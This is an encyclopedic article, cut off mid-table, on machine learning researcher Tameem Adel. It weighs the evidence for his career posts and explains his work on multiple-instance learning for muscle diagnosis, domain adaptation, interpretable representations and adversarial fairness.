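# Tameem Adel: career and research in machine learning

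## His posts from 2014 to the present, and the evidence for them

Tameem Adel is a machine learning researcher who took his doctorate in Canada in 2014 and has since worked in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. His thesis, signed Tameem Adel Hesham, was on diagnosing muscle disease from electrical recordings when only the muscle as a whole, not its parts, has a diagnosis. At the University of Cambridge, from 2017 to 2020, he worked on models that treat social groups fairly and make decisions people can understand. Several of his later papers, from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, concern continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks without access to data from earlier ones. The csauthors bibliography page *Tameem Adel* lists at least 29 of his papers between 2010 and 2025.

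*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a conventional program, such as one that sorts a list of numbers and so solves its task directly, from a machine learning algorithm, which processes data to produce a model that does the task. The task may be to choose among fixed categories (classification) or to predict a number (regression). In the standard case, supervised learning, every training example comes with an answer, or label, such as "normal" or "diseased", and the model has to label new examples reliably. A neural network is a model that passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers, or parameters, in those calculations. The network encodes its input in internal variables, which form a latent representation. These variables carry the information the model uses, but nobody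 has chosen them to match concepts a person would recognise.

Much of Adel's work is also Bayesian, which means that the model represents uncertainty as probabilities. It starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each possibility before new data arrive. It multiplies each of these by the likelihood, the probability of the new data if that possibility were true, and rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose that one in ten patients at a clinic has a muscle disease, so the prior for disease is 10%, and that a certain signal pattern appears in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. If a patient shows the pattern, disease has a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and health a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the posterior for disease is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. That would be the prior for a second test. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel,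 2025) applies the same rule to a model's parameters, using the posterior from one task as the prior for the next.

### The list of posts

The closest source to a career summary is a short profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) at Cambridge, where Adel was a research fellow. It dates only his doctorate (2014) and his fellowship (2017 to 2020). Sources for the earlier years include his thesis, Hesham's *Weakly Supervised Learning Algorithms and an Application to Electromyography* (2014), and a paper, Adel, Wong and Stashuk's *A Weakly Supervised Learning Approach based on Spectral Graph-Theoretic Grouping* (2015). The Cambridge Machine Learning Group lists Adel as a former member and notes where he went next. Sources for the NPL period include a trade news item from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, BINDT's *Subtera completes machine learning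 project* (2023), and the addresses on his own papers, such as Adel's *Similarity-Based Adaptation for Task-Aware and Task-Free Continual Learning* (2024).

An address on a paper is good evidence that an author belonged to an institution at about that time, but it seldom includes a job title and is poor evidence of when the post began or ended.

| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | PhD in Systems Design Engineering, University of Waterloo | Thesis by Hesham; LCFI profile |
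| August 2015 | Institute for Computing and Information Science, Radboud University, Nijmegen (job title unknown) | Address on the 2015 paper by Adel and colleagues |
| After the PhD, exact dates unknown | Postdoctoral researcher under Max Welling, Amsterdam Machine Learning Lab | LCFI profile |
| 2017 to 2020 | Research fellow, LCFI, and member of the Machine Learning Group, University of Cambridge | LCFI profile; former members of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group |
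| From 2020 | Lectureship, University of Glasgow | LCFI profile only |
| Undated | University Lecturer, University of Liverpool | Former members of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group only |
| June 2023 | Senior Research Scientist, NPL | News item by BINDT |
| June 2024 | NPL, with addresses in Teddington and Cambridge | 2024 papers by Adel and colleagues and by Adel alone |
| July 2025 | NPL, Maxwell Centre, Cambridge | 2025 survey by Adel |

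### Waterloo and the Netherlands

The thesis and the later papers clearly have the same author, despite the different surname. One thesis chapter is titled "Weakly Supervised Learning based on Spectral Graph-Theoretic Grouping", which is nearly word for word the title of the 2015 paper by Adel, Wong and Stashuk.

LCFI's profile names only Ali Ghodsi as Adel's doctoral adviser, but in the acknowledgements of his thesis Adel thanks "my supervisors Dr. Ali Ghodsi and Dr. Dan Stashuk". The thesis is the better authority, since Adel wrote it at the time and his examiners accepted it, so he had two supervisors and the profile is incomplete. Their contributions probably differed. Adel credits Ghodsi with guidance across related areas of research, and writes that Ghodsi's course on probabilistic graphical models (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) "was the beginning of an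 obsession for me". Stashuk, but not Ghodsi, co-wrote the 2015 paper, which used muscle recordings. His address on that paper is Systems Design Engineering, the department where Adel took his degree. LCFI may well have left Stashuk out because the profile is for an AI centre and Ghodsi was the supervisor on the machine learning side, but that is a guess.

In the acknowledgements, Hesham thanks Alexander Wong, the second author of the 2015 paper, for feedback on the thesis. The others he thanks there are Dan Lizotte, Marco Valtorta and Paul Fieguth, and he identifies Valtorta and Fieguth as members of the PhD committee.

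Adel's time at Radboud is harder to date. The 2015 paper gives two addresses for him, Radboud first and Waterloo second. Two addresses usually suggest that the author did the work at one institution and had moved to the other by publication, and the overlap with the thesis supports that reading here. The csauthors page also lists Radboud as his affiliation, without a date, but bibliography sites commonly take affiliations from papers, so this entry may come from the same paper.

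LCFI leaves out Radboud and lists the postdoctoral post under Welling in Amsterdam directly after the doctorate. The two accounts are compatible, since Adel could have gone to Nijmegen first and then to Amsterdam, or held overlapping appointments in the two cities, which are about an hour and a half apart. The simplest order is Waterloo, Nijmegen, Amsterdam, Cambridge, but the start and end dates of the Amsterdam post are unknown, and he could have held another short post before Cambridge. The topics of the five papers on his publication list for 2016 and 2017 are not enough on their own to date any of these posts. They cover sum-product networks (layered models that can compute exact probabilities efficiently), learning from incomplete data, adapting a model to a new source of data, and explaining a neural network's decisions.

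### The Cambridge fellowship

LCFI, an interdisciplinary research centre in Cambridge, opened in October 2016 to study the opportunities and problems that artificial intelligence brings. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research, funds the centre, which began with partners at the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Latest News*, Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller were involved from the launch, where Stephen Hawking spoke.

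Ghahramani, a professor in the Department of Engineering, ran the Machine Learning Group. Weller had joined it in October 2014 after a doctorate at Columbia University, and worked on inference in graphical models, which means computing what a model implies about unobserved quantities. In March 2017 he won a research fellowship in memory of David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist and earlier member of the group. Weller also led LCFI's project on trust and transparency.

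The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes that project's three strands. Under transparency, researchers were to find ways to make the reasons for a system's predictions interpretable. Under reliability, they were to seek guarantees that a system would perform well in settings unlike its training data, or ways for it to detect that conditions had changed too far and switch to a fallback. The third strand, trustworthiness, concerned systems that infer what people believe and want. The project's members expected such systems to collaborate better with people, but warned that the same ability could be used to deceive and manipulate. Adel's Cambridge papers on interpretable representations fit the first strand most clearly. His LCFI profile includes the opening description of this project almost word for word.

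Adel may have come to Cambridge to fill a post that the Cambridge Machine Learning Group advertised on 29 November 2016. *Postdoc position to study Trust and Transparency aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited applications by 19 December for a new three-year post in Weller's project, whose holder would belong to both LCFI and the Machine Learning Group. Adel's fellowship ran from 2017 to 2020, his profile connects him with the project, and the group lists him as a former member, all of which fit the post. But the advertisement predates the appointment, and in August 2017 the group announced two more research positions, of up to 24 months with a possible extension. That he filled the LCFI post is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

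The same documents show that Adel was formally a member of the Machine Learning Group, not only an outside co-author of Weller's. The group's site also has a page for him, which lists four papers from 2018 to 2021. Weller is an author of all four and Ghahramani of two. But the Machine Learning Group was Ghahramani's, and Weller was a fellow member who led the LCFI project. Cambridge now treats the two men's groups as separate. The lab's site, which announced Weller's promotion to Director of Research, lists Weller and Ghahramani separately in its menu of groups (Computational and Biological Learning Lab, 2022). Without a membership list for a group of Weller's own from 2017 to 2020, there is not enough evidence to say that Adel was formally in "Weller's group". Who supervised him day to day is also unknown.

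### Glasgow or Liverpool

The evidence is weakest for the three years after the fellowship. According to LCFI, Adel left in 2020 to take up a lectureship at the University of Glasgow, but the Machine Learning Group's list of former members has him as "now a University Lecturer at University of Liverpool". Neither university appears to have a staff page for him online, but this is only weak evidence against either post, because universities often remove such pages when people leave.

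Both Cambridge sources have weaknesses. LCFI employed him and should know when he left, but it was less well placed to know what happened afterwards, and its wording may record a plan that later changed. The Liverpool entry is undated. Somebody has edited the list fairly recently, since one former member's entry gives a job "as of 2025", but Adel's entry does not mention NPL, where he was working by June 2023. Unless he kept a lectureship alongside the NPL post, his entry is out of date, and "now" could refer to any point between 2020 and his move to NPL.

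According to both sources, he left for a lectureship at a British university. He may have gone to Glasgow and then to Liverpool, or accepted a post at one and taken up a post at the other. Glasgow is slightly more likely for 2020, because LCFI gives a date for that post, but neither post is confirmed by the university concerned. The publication list has one paper from 2021, none from 2022 and two from 2023, but it gives titles and venues without the affiliations that would show where he was working. The obvious place to check is the affiliations printed on the papers themselves.

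### NPL

The earliest evidence of Adel at NPL is from 7 June 2023, when BINDT reported that Subtera, a pipework inspection company, had finished a project with NPL on detecting corrosion and moisture by machine learning. The project had funding from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. BINDT quoted Adel as "Senior Research Scientist, NPL". He had probably joined some months earlier, since the project was already complete and he spoke for NPL's side of it, but his start date is unknown.

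Adel's publications give two different addresses for NPL. The 2024 chapter about trustworthy AI, which he wrote with colleagues, lists the Department of Data Science at NPL's site in Teddington, south-west London. His continual learning paper, submitted in December 2023 and published in June 2024, lists NPL at the Maxwell Centre, a University of Cambridge building. Both papers date from the same month, so the difference does not mark a change of job. The second address is not evidence of a new University of Cambridge appointment either, because it lists NPL as his employer. He probably worked for NPL from an office in Cambridge. His survey of July 2025, the latest dated evidence of the post, gives the same Cambridge address.

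There is no direct evidence of Adel's post in 2026. He is absent from a December 2025 copy of NPL's *People Full List*, but so are Sam Bilson and Mark Levene, two of his three co-authors on the 2024 chapter. The third, Andrew Thompson, is listed as a senior scientist. The list is not limited to current staff, since it includes outside visitors and historical figures such as Alan Turing. An August 2026 copy of NPL's *Data science and AI team* page has only twelve names, and both Adel and Thompson are missing. The page may therefore cover only part of the team, so Adel's absence is weak evidence that he has left.

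## Learning from incomplete labels and shifting data, Waterloo to Amsterdam

Adel's doctoral research began with the diagnosis of muscle disorders. A muscle consists of motor units, each made up of a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it activates. When the muscle contracts, a needle electrode records the combined electrical activity of its units as an electromyographic (EMG) signal, which software separates into one train of pulses per unit. Doctors use the pulses to help decide whether a muscle is normal, myopathic (the fibres are diseased) or neurogenic (the nerve supply is diseased). According to Adel's thesis, signed Hesham, myopathic disorders shrink or kill fibres, so the pulses are generally smaller than normal. Neurogenic disorders destroy whole units, and the surviving units gain fibres, so their pulses tend to be larger.

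The diagnosis applies to the muscle as a whole, not to each of its units. In *Generative Multiple-Instance Learning Models For Quantitative Electromyography*, Adel, Urner and colleagues (2013) usually had 15 to 25 units per muscle, and labelling each one by hand takes a specialist a long time. Their team included Stashuk, the computer scientist Dan Lizotte and the Mayo Clinic neurologist Benn Smith. Nearly all the units in a normal muscle are normal, so the muscle's label also fits its units. But a myopathic or neurogenic muscle usually contains normal units as well as diseased ones. Earlier classifiers, including one that Adel published in 2012, gave every unit the label of its muscle and so learned from many normal units marked as diseased.

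This is a case of multiple-instance learning, in which only groups ("bags") of examples ("instances") have labels. Here the muscle is the bag and its motor units are the instances. Thomas Dietterich and colleagues introduced the setting in 1997 for a pharmaceutical problem. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to its target if at least one of them fits, but chemists know only whether the molecule binds. Dietterich and colleagues' MUSK dataset, with 92 molecules and 476 shapes, became a standard benchmark, and Adel used it alongside the muscle data.

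### Spectral grouping

One of Adel's solutions is to guess the missing labels and then train an ordinary classifier. He puts all the units from myopathic muscles into one graph and all those from neurogenic muscles into another. Each unit is a node, and the more similar two units' recordings are, the greater the weight of the edge between them. The algorithm divides each graph into two groups, A and B, by looking for a low value of

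cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

where cut(A, B) is the total weight of the edges between the groups and vol(A) is the sum of the edge weights at every node in A. Dividing by volume discourages the algorithm from splitting off a single odd unit. An exact solution is impractical for large graphs, so spectral clustering solves an easier version. It turns the edge weights into a matrix, uses the matrix's first two eigenvectors as coordinates for the units, and sorts the units into two clusters by position. Adel labels the larger group diseased and the smaller one normal, on the assumption that most units in diseased muscles are diseased. A classifier then trains on these provisional labels together with the reliable ones from normal muscles.

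The outcome depends heavily on the graph's similarity measure. Standard graphs connect units within a fixed distance of each other, or connect each unit to a fixed number of neighbours. Neither rule suits data that are dense in some regions and sparse in others. Adel designed two graphs based on how each distance compares with the unit's distances from all the others. Both keep strong similarities unchanged and reduce weaker ones along a bell curve. One then removes links below a cut-off, while the other removes weak links at random, with the weakest removed most often.

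Adel also tested the graphs on three public datasets with known groups. On 2,310 outdoor images in seven classes, the best new graph scored 58.1% on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, against about 25% for the standard graphs. The advantage was much smaller on measurements of abalone (90.3% against 88.6%), and nearly every graph scored 100% on Swiss banknotes.

### Generative multiple-instance models

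The 2013 paper takes a different approach and models how a muscle produces its recordings. Adel names each model after the order of its variables: B for the bag's label, I for the instance labels and F for the features measured on each instance. In the BIF model, the muscle's label sets the probabilities of its units' labels, and each unit's label sets the probabilities of its features. For a muscle with m units,

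P(B, I, F) = P(B) × P(I₁|B) P(F₁|I₁) × … × P(Iₘ|B) P(Fₘ|Iₘ)

A unit's features therefore depend on the diagnosis only through the unit's own label, so a normal unit looks the same in a healthy muscle as in a diseased one. Medical knowledge is also easy to include. Myopathic muscles almost never contain neurogenic units, so Adel sets the probability of finding one there to zero.

The FIB model reverses the arrows, so the features determine the unit labels and the unit labels determine the diagnosis. This lets any standard classifier predict the unit labels from the features. But FIB can produce a muscle with both myopathic and neurogenic units, so Adel has to add an artificial "impossible" diagnosis for that case. FIB also requires every sample from a diseased muscle to include at least one diseased unit, whereas BIF allows for the needle finding only normal units. In the IBF model, the unit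 labels determine both the diagnosis and the features. IBF can also produce impossible muscles, and it cannot use a standard classifier for the unit labels, so Adel did not test it.

An invented example with two labels, normal and diseased, shows how BIF reaches a diagnosis. Suppose half of the muscles a clinic examines are diseased, 60% of the units in a diseased muscle are diseased, and all units in a normal muscle are normal. Suppose also that 70% of diseased units and 10% of normal ones give weak pulses. A new muscle has two units, one with a weak pulse and one with an ordinary pulse.

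- If the muscle is normal, the probability of these readings is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- If the muscle is diseased, each unit may be diseased or normal. The probability of the weak pulse is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, and that of the ordinary pulse is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. Together they have a probability of 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.248.

Since the two diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the muscle is diseased is 0.248 / (0.248 + 0.09), or about 73%. Adel uses this probability as a measure of confidence. To choose the diagnosis, he uses only the most likely set of unit labels under each diagnosis. For a diseased muscle, the most likely labels are diseased for the unit with the weak pulse and normal for the other, which gives (0.6 × 0.7) × (0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.15. This is still more than 0.09, so the diagnosis is the same.

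In practice nobody knows these percentages in advance, and the unit labels that would reveal them are missing. Adel therefore estimates labels and parameters in turn, a method called hard expectation-maximisation:

1. Give every unit the label of its muscle.
2. Treat the labels as correct. Count how often each unit label occurs in each type of muscle, and fit a distribution of the features for each unit label.
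3. Relabel every unit. In a myopathic muscle, for example, a unit becomes normal or myopathic, whichever gives the larger value of P(I|B) × P(F|I).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no label changes.

If the muscle in the example were part of the training data, its second unit would start out labeled diseased. Step 3 would relabel it normal, since 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is greater than 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

### Accuracy on muscles and molecules

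For the muscle data, Adel trained on all muscles but one, diagnosed the one left out, and repeated this for every muscle. He described each unit by eight features, such as the height of its pulse and the number of peaks. The table gives the accuracies reported in the thesis.

| Method | Upper leg | Lower leg | MUSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units take their muscle's label, logistic regression | 84% | 82.3% | Not tested |
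| Spectral grouping, best new graph | 95% | 96.1% | Not tested |
| BIF, features treated as independent | 95.5% | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| FIB, best classifier | 83.8% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

Both ways of handling the missing labels clearly improved diagnosis, but the size of the gain from grouping is uncertain. The 2015 version of that work by Adel and colleagues gives the same 95% for the upper leg but a baseline of 81%, so the gain is 14 points instead of 11. Adel writes that standard graphs brought little improvement in early trials, but neither version gives their diagnostic accuracy. The figures are therefore better evidence for provisional labels than for the new graphs.

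The dataset sizes also differ. Hesham gives 99 upper-leg and 95 lower-leg muscles, while the 2013 paper has 88 and 70, yet the BIF accuracies are identical. The smaller numbers must be the right ones for these results, because 84 muscles out of 88 is 95.5% and 69 out of 70 is 98.6%, whereas no whole number of muscles out of 99 or 95 gives either percentage.

The 2013 paper also includes a check on the unit labels, for which Adel labelled the units by hand, without using his labels in training. BIF's labels matched his on 98.4% of upper-leg units and 94.6% of lower-leg units. This is encouraging, but Adel was the only judge and had helped design the model. He had also chosen the eight features in earlier work on previous versions of the same data, which probably inflates every method's results a little.

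FIB was much less reliable. It diagnosed only 25% of upper-leg muscles correctly when used with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that Adel and colleagues ran on default settings. Random guessing among three labels would get about 33%, although they describe FIB's results as much better than chance.

BIF needs many separate muscles to learn how the mix of units varies. When Adel merged all muscles with the same diagnosis into one large bag, BIF's accuracy fell to 89.1% on the upper leg and 91.3% on the lower leg. Grouping was unaffected because it pools the units anyway.

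On MUSK the order of the methods was the same, but the results were weaker. Adel did not try grouping there, because many binding molecules have too few binding shapes to form a cluster. BIF's accuracy of 86.5% was well below the best published result, which was 96.8% according to the 2013 paper. Modelling the correlations between features lowered BIF's accuracy to 69.6%, probably because there was too little data. Even after Adel had compressed more than 160 features to 76, a full table of their variances and correlations had 2,926 entries to estimate from only 476 shapes.

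### Sum-product networks

For data with many features, Adel replaced BIF's feature distributions with sum-product networks, which can represent complicated dependencies. These networks start from distributions of single features. A product node multiplies distributions of different features, which treats them as independent, and a sum node takes a weighted average of distributions of the same features.

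Suppose that 30% of shapes are of type 1 and 70% are of type 2, and that two features are independent within each type. They are high with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 in type 1, and 0.1 and 0.2 in type 2. The probability that both are high is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.23. The two features are correlated across all shapes, although each product multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. The calculation needs one pass through the network, so its running time is proportional to the network's size.

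The hard part is finding a good arrangement of nodes. At each step, a leading method at the time, by Robert Gens and Pedro Domingos, either separates the features into independent groups or sorts the examples into clusters. Either kind of split can divide a block of examples and features that belong together. Adel and Ghodsi's algorithm searches the rows (examples) and columns (features) of the data table at once for a block that is close to rank one, meaning that its rows are all roughly multiples of the same pattern. A sum node then separates the examples in the block from the rest. Within the block's examples, a product node separates the block's features from the others, and the algorithm repeats the search in each of the three parts.

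With the new networks, BIF's accuracy on MUSK rose from 86.5% to 91%, compared with 90.1% for networks built by Gens and Domingos's method. Each of the 92 molecules accounts for 1.1 percentage points, so the two methods differ by less than one molecule. The speed gain is the stronger result, since the new algorithm took 40% as long to learn a network. The thesis reports tests of it only on MUSK. Adel and Ghodsi reported a wider set of experiments, including image completion and digit recognition, in a separate paper that was under review in 2014.

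### Domain adaptation

With Alexander Wong, Adel then worked on a related problem, in which labels exist but come from a different source of data. For example, a spam filter trained on one person's email may have to work on another's. Researchers call the labelled data the source and the new, unlabelled data the target. Many domain adaptation methods assume covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs, P(x), may differ between source and target, but the relation of input to label, P(y|x), is the same.

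This assumption can fail. In *A Probabilistic Covariate Shift Assumption for Domain Adaptation*, Adel and Wong (2015) give the example "I love the story but not the music", which would earn different ratings in a film review and a music review. They therefore assume only that a source label probably still holds in the target. They train a support vector machine on the source data to find a boundary between two classes, and treat the labels of examples farther from that boundary as more likely to carry over.

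As in the thesis, a similarity graph then settles the labels. If pᵢ is the probability that target example i is positive, the algorithm multiplies the similarity of two neighbouring examples by

1 + 4(pᵢ − ½)(pⱼ − ½)

Two examples that are both 90% likely to be positive get a factor of 1.64, which makes the algorithm more likely to group them together. If one is 90% likely to be positive and the other 10%, the factor is 0.36. If either is 50% likely, the factor is 1 and only their similarity counts. The algorithm then cuts the graph into two reasonably balanced groups.

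Adel and Wong report state-of-the-art results on Amazon reviews, a benchmark for classifying opinions. They also derive a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is higher when target examples lie far from the source boundary and close to one another. The proof requires labels to vary smoothly with the input, which Adel and Wong do not assume for the Amazon data.

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with a Relaxed Covariate Shift Assumption* (2017), Adel, Zhao and Wong extended the idea to any number of classes. Han Zhao, then at Carnegie Mellon University, later worked with Adel on continual learning. The paper lists Adel at the University of Manchester, which suggests another post, probably a short one, before Cambridge.

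In this version, the source classifier gives a probability l(x) for its preferred label among k classes. The chance that the target label is different is

p(x) = exp(−λ |l(x) − 1/k|)

where λ controls how quickly doubt fades as confidence rises. With two classes and an invented λ of 5, a source label held with 95% confidence has an 11% chance of changing, and one held with 55% confidence has a 78% chance. The formula is odd at the extreme. At 50% confidence it makes a change certain, although a coin-flip guess between two labels should be wrong only half the time. The effect is probably limited, because the model does not use p(x) to flip labels directly.

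Instead, the model treats p(x) as an extra measurement alongside the input x, and learns a latent representation z that accounts for both. The exact posterior for z is intractable, so Adel and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. A neural network proposes a bell-shaped distribution q for each example, and training maximises

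E_q[log P(x, p(x) | z)] − KL(q(z | x, p(x)) ‖ P(z))

The first term is larger when z contains enough information to reconstruct x and p(x). The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior for z. The algorithm then clusters the values of z and matches each source label to the cluster that holds most of the examples with that label. The team tested the method on Amazon reviews and on two image datasets for pedestrian detection.

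Matching by majority works only if most examples in each class keep their label, much as the thesis relied on diseased units outnumbering normal ones. The methods in both papers with Wong also rely on labels changing mainly where the source classifier is unsure, which is not always true. For example, reviewers may use "unpredictable" to praise a film's plot but to criticize a car's steering. A classifier trained on film reviews could be confident that the word is positive and so misjudge a car review, and these methods would give that error a low probability.

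## Interpretable and fair models at Cambridge, 2017 to 2020

At Cambridge, Adel tried to make latent representations understandable to people and to remove information from them that could lead to unfair decisions. In his work on domain adaptation, such representations only had to be useful to the model. Adrian Weller co-wrote five papers with him on these and related topics, and Zoubin Ghahramani also co-wrote the two main ones. Adel also worked on continual learning in these years, including a method called CLAW.

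### Interpretable representations

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two neural networks: an encoder that compresses an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, into a few latent variables, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Training does not assign a meaning to each variable, so one variable may encode both a digit's thickness and its slant. Several earlier methods trained models for accuracy and interpretability together. This can make a model less accurate, because the representation that fits the data best is rarely the easiest to understand. For example, β-VAE pushes the latent variables to be statistically independent, which sometimes makes the rebuilt images blurrier. Joint training also cannot be used to explain a model that has already been trained.

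Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, define interpretability as a simple relationship to something people understand. In practice, they use a linear relationship to side information, which consists of attributes, such as thickness, that a person has recorded for a small share of the examples. Their first method, the interpretable lens variable model (ILVM), keeps the trained model unchanged and transforms its latent variables, z, into a new set, z*, whose weighted sums predict the side information.

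The transformation has to be reversible. Suppose that one variable in a model equals thickness plus slant, and another equals thickness minus slant. Half their sum is the thickness and half their difference is the slant. Adding and subtracting the new pair gives back the old one, so the change loses nothing. Real networks mix attributes in less tidy ways, so ILVM uses a normalising flow, which is a chain of small reversible steps of the form

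f(z) = z + u h(wᵀz + b)

Here w and b select a region of the latent space, h is a nonlinear function, and u sets how far and in what direction the step moves the points in that region. Training adjusts the steps until z* accounts for both z and the side information. The model treats an unrecorded attribute as another unknown, much as Adel's thesis treated the labels of motor units.

The original model does not change, so its accuracy cannot fall. But z* contains only information that is already in z, so if the network has discarded information about thickness, no lens can recover it.

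The second method, the jointly learnt variable model (JLVM), gives up this guarantee and learns z* from the data itself. It seeks a high value of

I(z*, s) − β I(z*, x)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards z* for information about the attributes s, and the second penalises it for information about the input x. On its own this formula would favour discarding everything except the attributes, so JLVM also has the usual VAE goal of rebuilding x, and β sets the balance. Adel and colleagues show that the penalty takes the form of a second KL divergence, the kind of term that already keeps a VAE's representation close to its prior. Compressing the input therefore works like extra regularisation, which restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely.

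People decide what counts as interpretable, because they choose the attributes. To save them work, Adel and colleagues propose a rule for choosing which example an expert should describe next. For example, a model might give even odds that a digit is thick or thin. If half the plausible settings of z* clearly imply "thick" and the other half "thin", the expert's answer will rule out half of them, and the rule gives the example a score of one bit. If every setting implies even odds, the answer will rule out none, and the score is zero. Choosing examples only by how uncertain the model is would treat both cases the same.

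They measured interpretability by finding the latent variable most informative about each attribute and testing how well a linear classifier predicts the attribute from that variable alone. They compared their methods with InfoGAN, an earlier model designed to learn meaningful variables without labelled attributes. The table also gives test log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits new data (closer to zero is better).

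| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | 3D chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side information | Digit, thickness | Lighting, saturation | Angle, width |
| Interpretability, ILVM | 95.2% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Interpretability, JLVM | 89.8% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| Interpretability, InfoGAN | 83.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| Log-likelihood, ILVM | −110.4 | −189.5 | −177 |
| Log-likelihood, JLVM | −111.1 | −194.8 | −183.2 |

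JLVM showed the expected trade-off between interpretability and fit. It was more interpretable than ILVM on house numbers and chairs, the datasets where it lost the most fit. Adel and colleagues attribute this advantage to the datasets having few variations of each object. That explanation suits the house numbers but not the chairs, since each of the 1,393 chairs appears from 62 viewpoints. More likely, JLVM was more interpretable because it can use the whole image, whereas ILVM depends on what the VAE kept.

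The comparison with InfoGAN favours the new methods because the measure rewards a linear relation to the chosen attributes, and ILVM and JLVM use labelled examples to learn that relation. It is also unclear how Adel and colleagues arrived at percentages, because they define the score as a sum of logarithms of probabilities, which cannot be positive.

They also returned to the muscle data from Adel's 2013 paper. Both methods separated healthy, myopathic and neurogenic cases better than a VAE did, though the diagnoses were the side information. In a test closer to practical use, they applied the lens to a hidden layer of a network that classified rotated digits. Two images with the same orientation produced similar patterns after the transformation but not before it. This illustration used three images, and they call it preliminary.

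Both methods can reveal only the attributes that someone chose to record. For example, a lens trained on thickness would not expose a model's reliance on the colour of the paper. Esser and colleagues (2020) later reduced the labelling effort in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Their method also attaches a reversible network to an existing model, but a user can define a concept by sketching just two images, and one version needs no supervision.

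### Two definitions of fairness

In his work on fairness, Adel wanted to represent data so that a classifier could not infer a particular attribute, such as race or gender. Deleting the attribute from the input is not enough, because other inputs may reveal it. An address, for instance, can be a strong clue to race.

Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *One-Network Adversarial Fairness*, use two definitions of fairness. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The approval rates are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The first definition, the absence of disparate impact, requires a gap of zero:

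P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)

where ŷ is the decision and s is the sensitive attribute. The second, the absence of disparate mistreatment, concerns errors. Both groups must have the same false positive rate (here, the share of bad borrowers whom the bank approves) and the same false negative rate (the share of good borrowers whom it refuses).

The definitions can conflict. Suppose that 60 applicants in the first group and 40 in the second would repay, and that the bank approves exactly those people. It makes no errors, so there is no disparate mistreatment, but the approval gap is still 0.2. If the bank instead approves the best 50 in each group, the gap disappears. But it refuses 10 of the 60 applicants in the first group who would repay, and approves 10 of the 60 in the second group who would not. It makes no other errors, so both error rates differ between the groups by about 17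 percentage points. Adel and colleagues give a version of their method for each definition and do not argue for one over the other.

### One network as classifier and adversary

The method uses adversarial training, in which a model learns alongside a second predictor and pays a penalty when that predictor succeeds. Adel and colleagues start with an ordinary neural network and make two additions near its output. A new layer, g, produces a representation of each person. Above it, beside the original classifier f, they place an adversary, φ, that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from this representation. The objective is

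min over g and f of [ L(f(g(x)), y) − β · min over φ of L(φ(g(x)), s) ]

where L is the average error, y is the correct label and β is the weight given to fairness. The layer g therefore learns a representation from which f can predict the label but even a well-trained φ cannot predict the group. Without f in the objective, g could succeed by turning everybody into the same number. (The paper prints the inner "min" as "max". That would make the adversary maximise its own errors, contrary to the description in the text.)

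A neural network learns by computing how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This signal, the gradient, passes backwards from the output through the layers. The adversary uses its gradient as usual and gets better at predicting the group, but the algorithm reverses the gradient's sign before it reaches g. If raising a value in the representation would help the adversary, g learns to lower it. The gradient from f reaches g unchanged, so both sides train at once in a single network. Earlier adversarial methods used as many as four separate networks, which can be unstable to train together.

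Researchers first used gradient reversal in domain adaptation, to make source and target data indistinguishable. Adel and colleagues applied it to fairness. Raff and Sylvester had posted a similar method for existing networks, in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018), about six months before the conference where Adel and colleagues' paper appeared.

To target disparate mistreatment, Adel and colleagues weight the adversary's loss on each person by the classifier's error on that person. The representation then has to hide group membership mainly for people the classifier misclassifies. They also offer a variant that addresses a common weakness of adversarial training, in which the adversary fails only because the representation covers a narrow part of the data. The variant fills each small training batch by repeatedly adding the candidate least like the examples already in it.

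### Accuracy and fairness

The team tested the method on two standard datasets. COMPAS has records of 5,278 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, with race (black or white) as the sensitive attribute. Adult has records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table includes two of the ten earlier methods in the published results, one by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues and one by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. "Decision gap" is the measure of disparate impact.

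| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Decision gap | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no fairness term | 89.3% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS, one-network method | 88.4% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS, with diverse batches | 88.7% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
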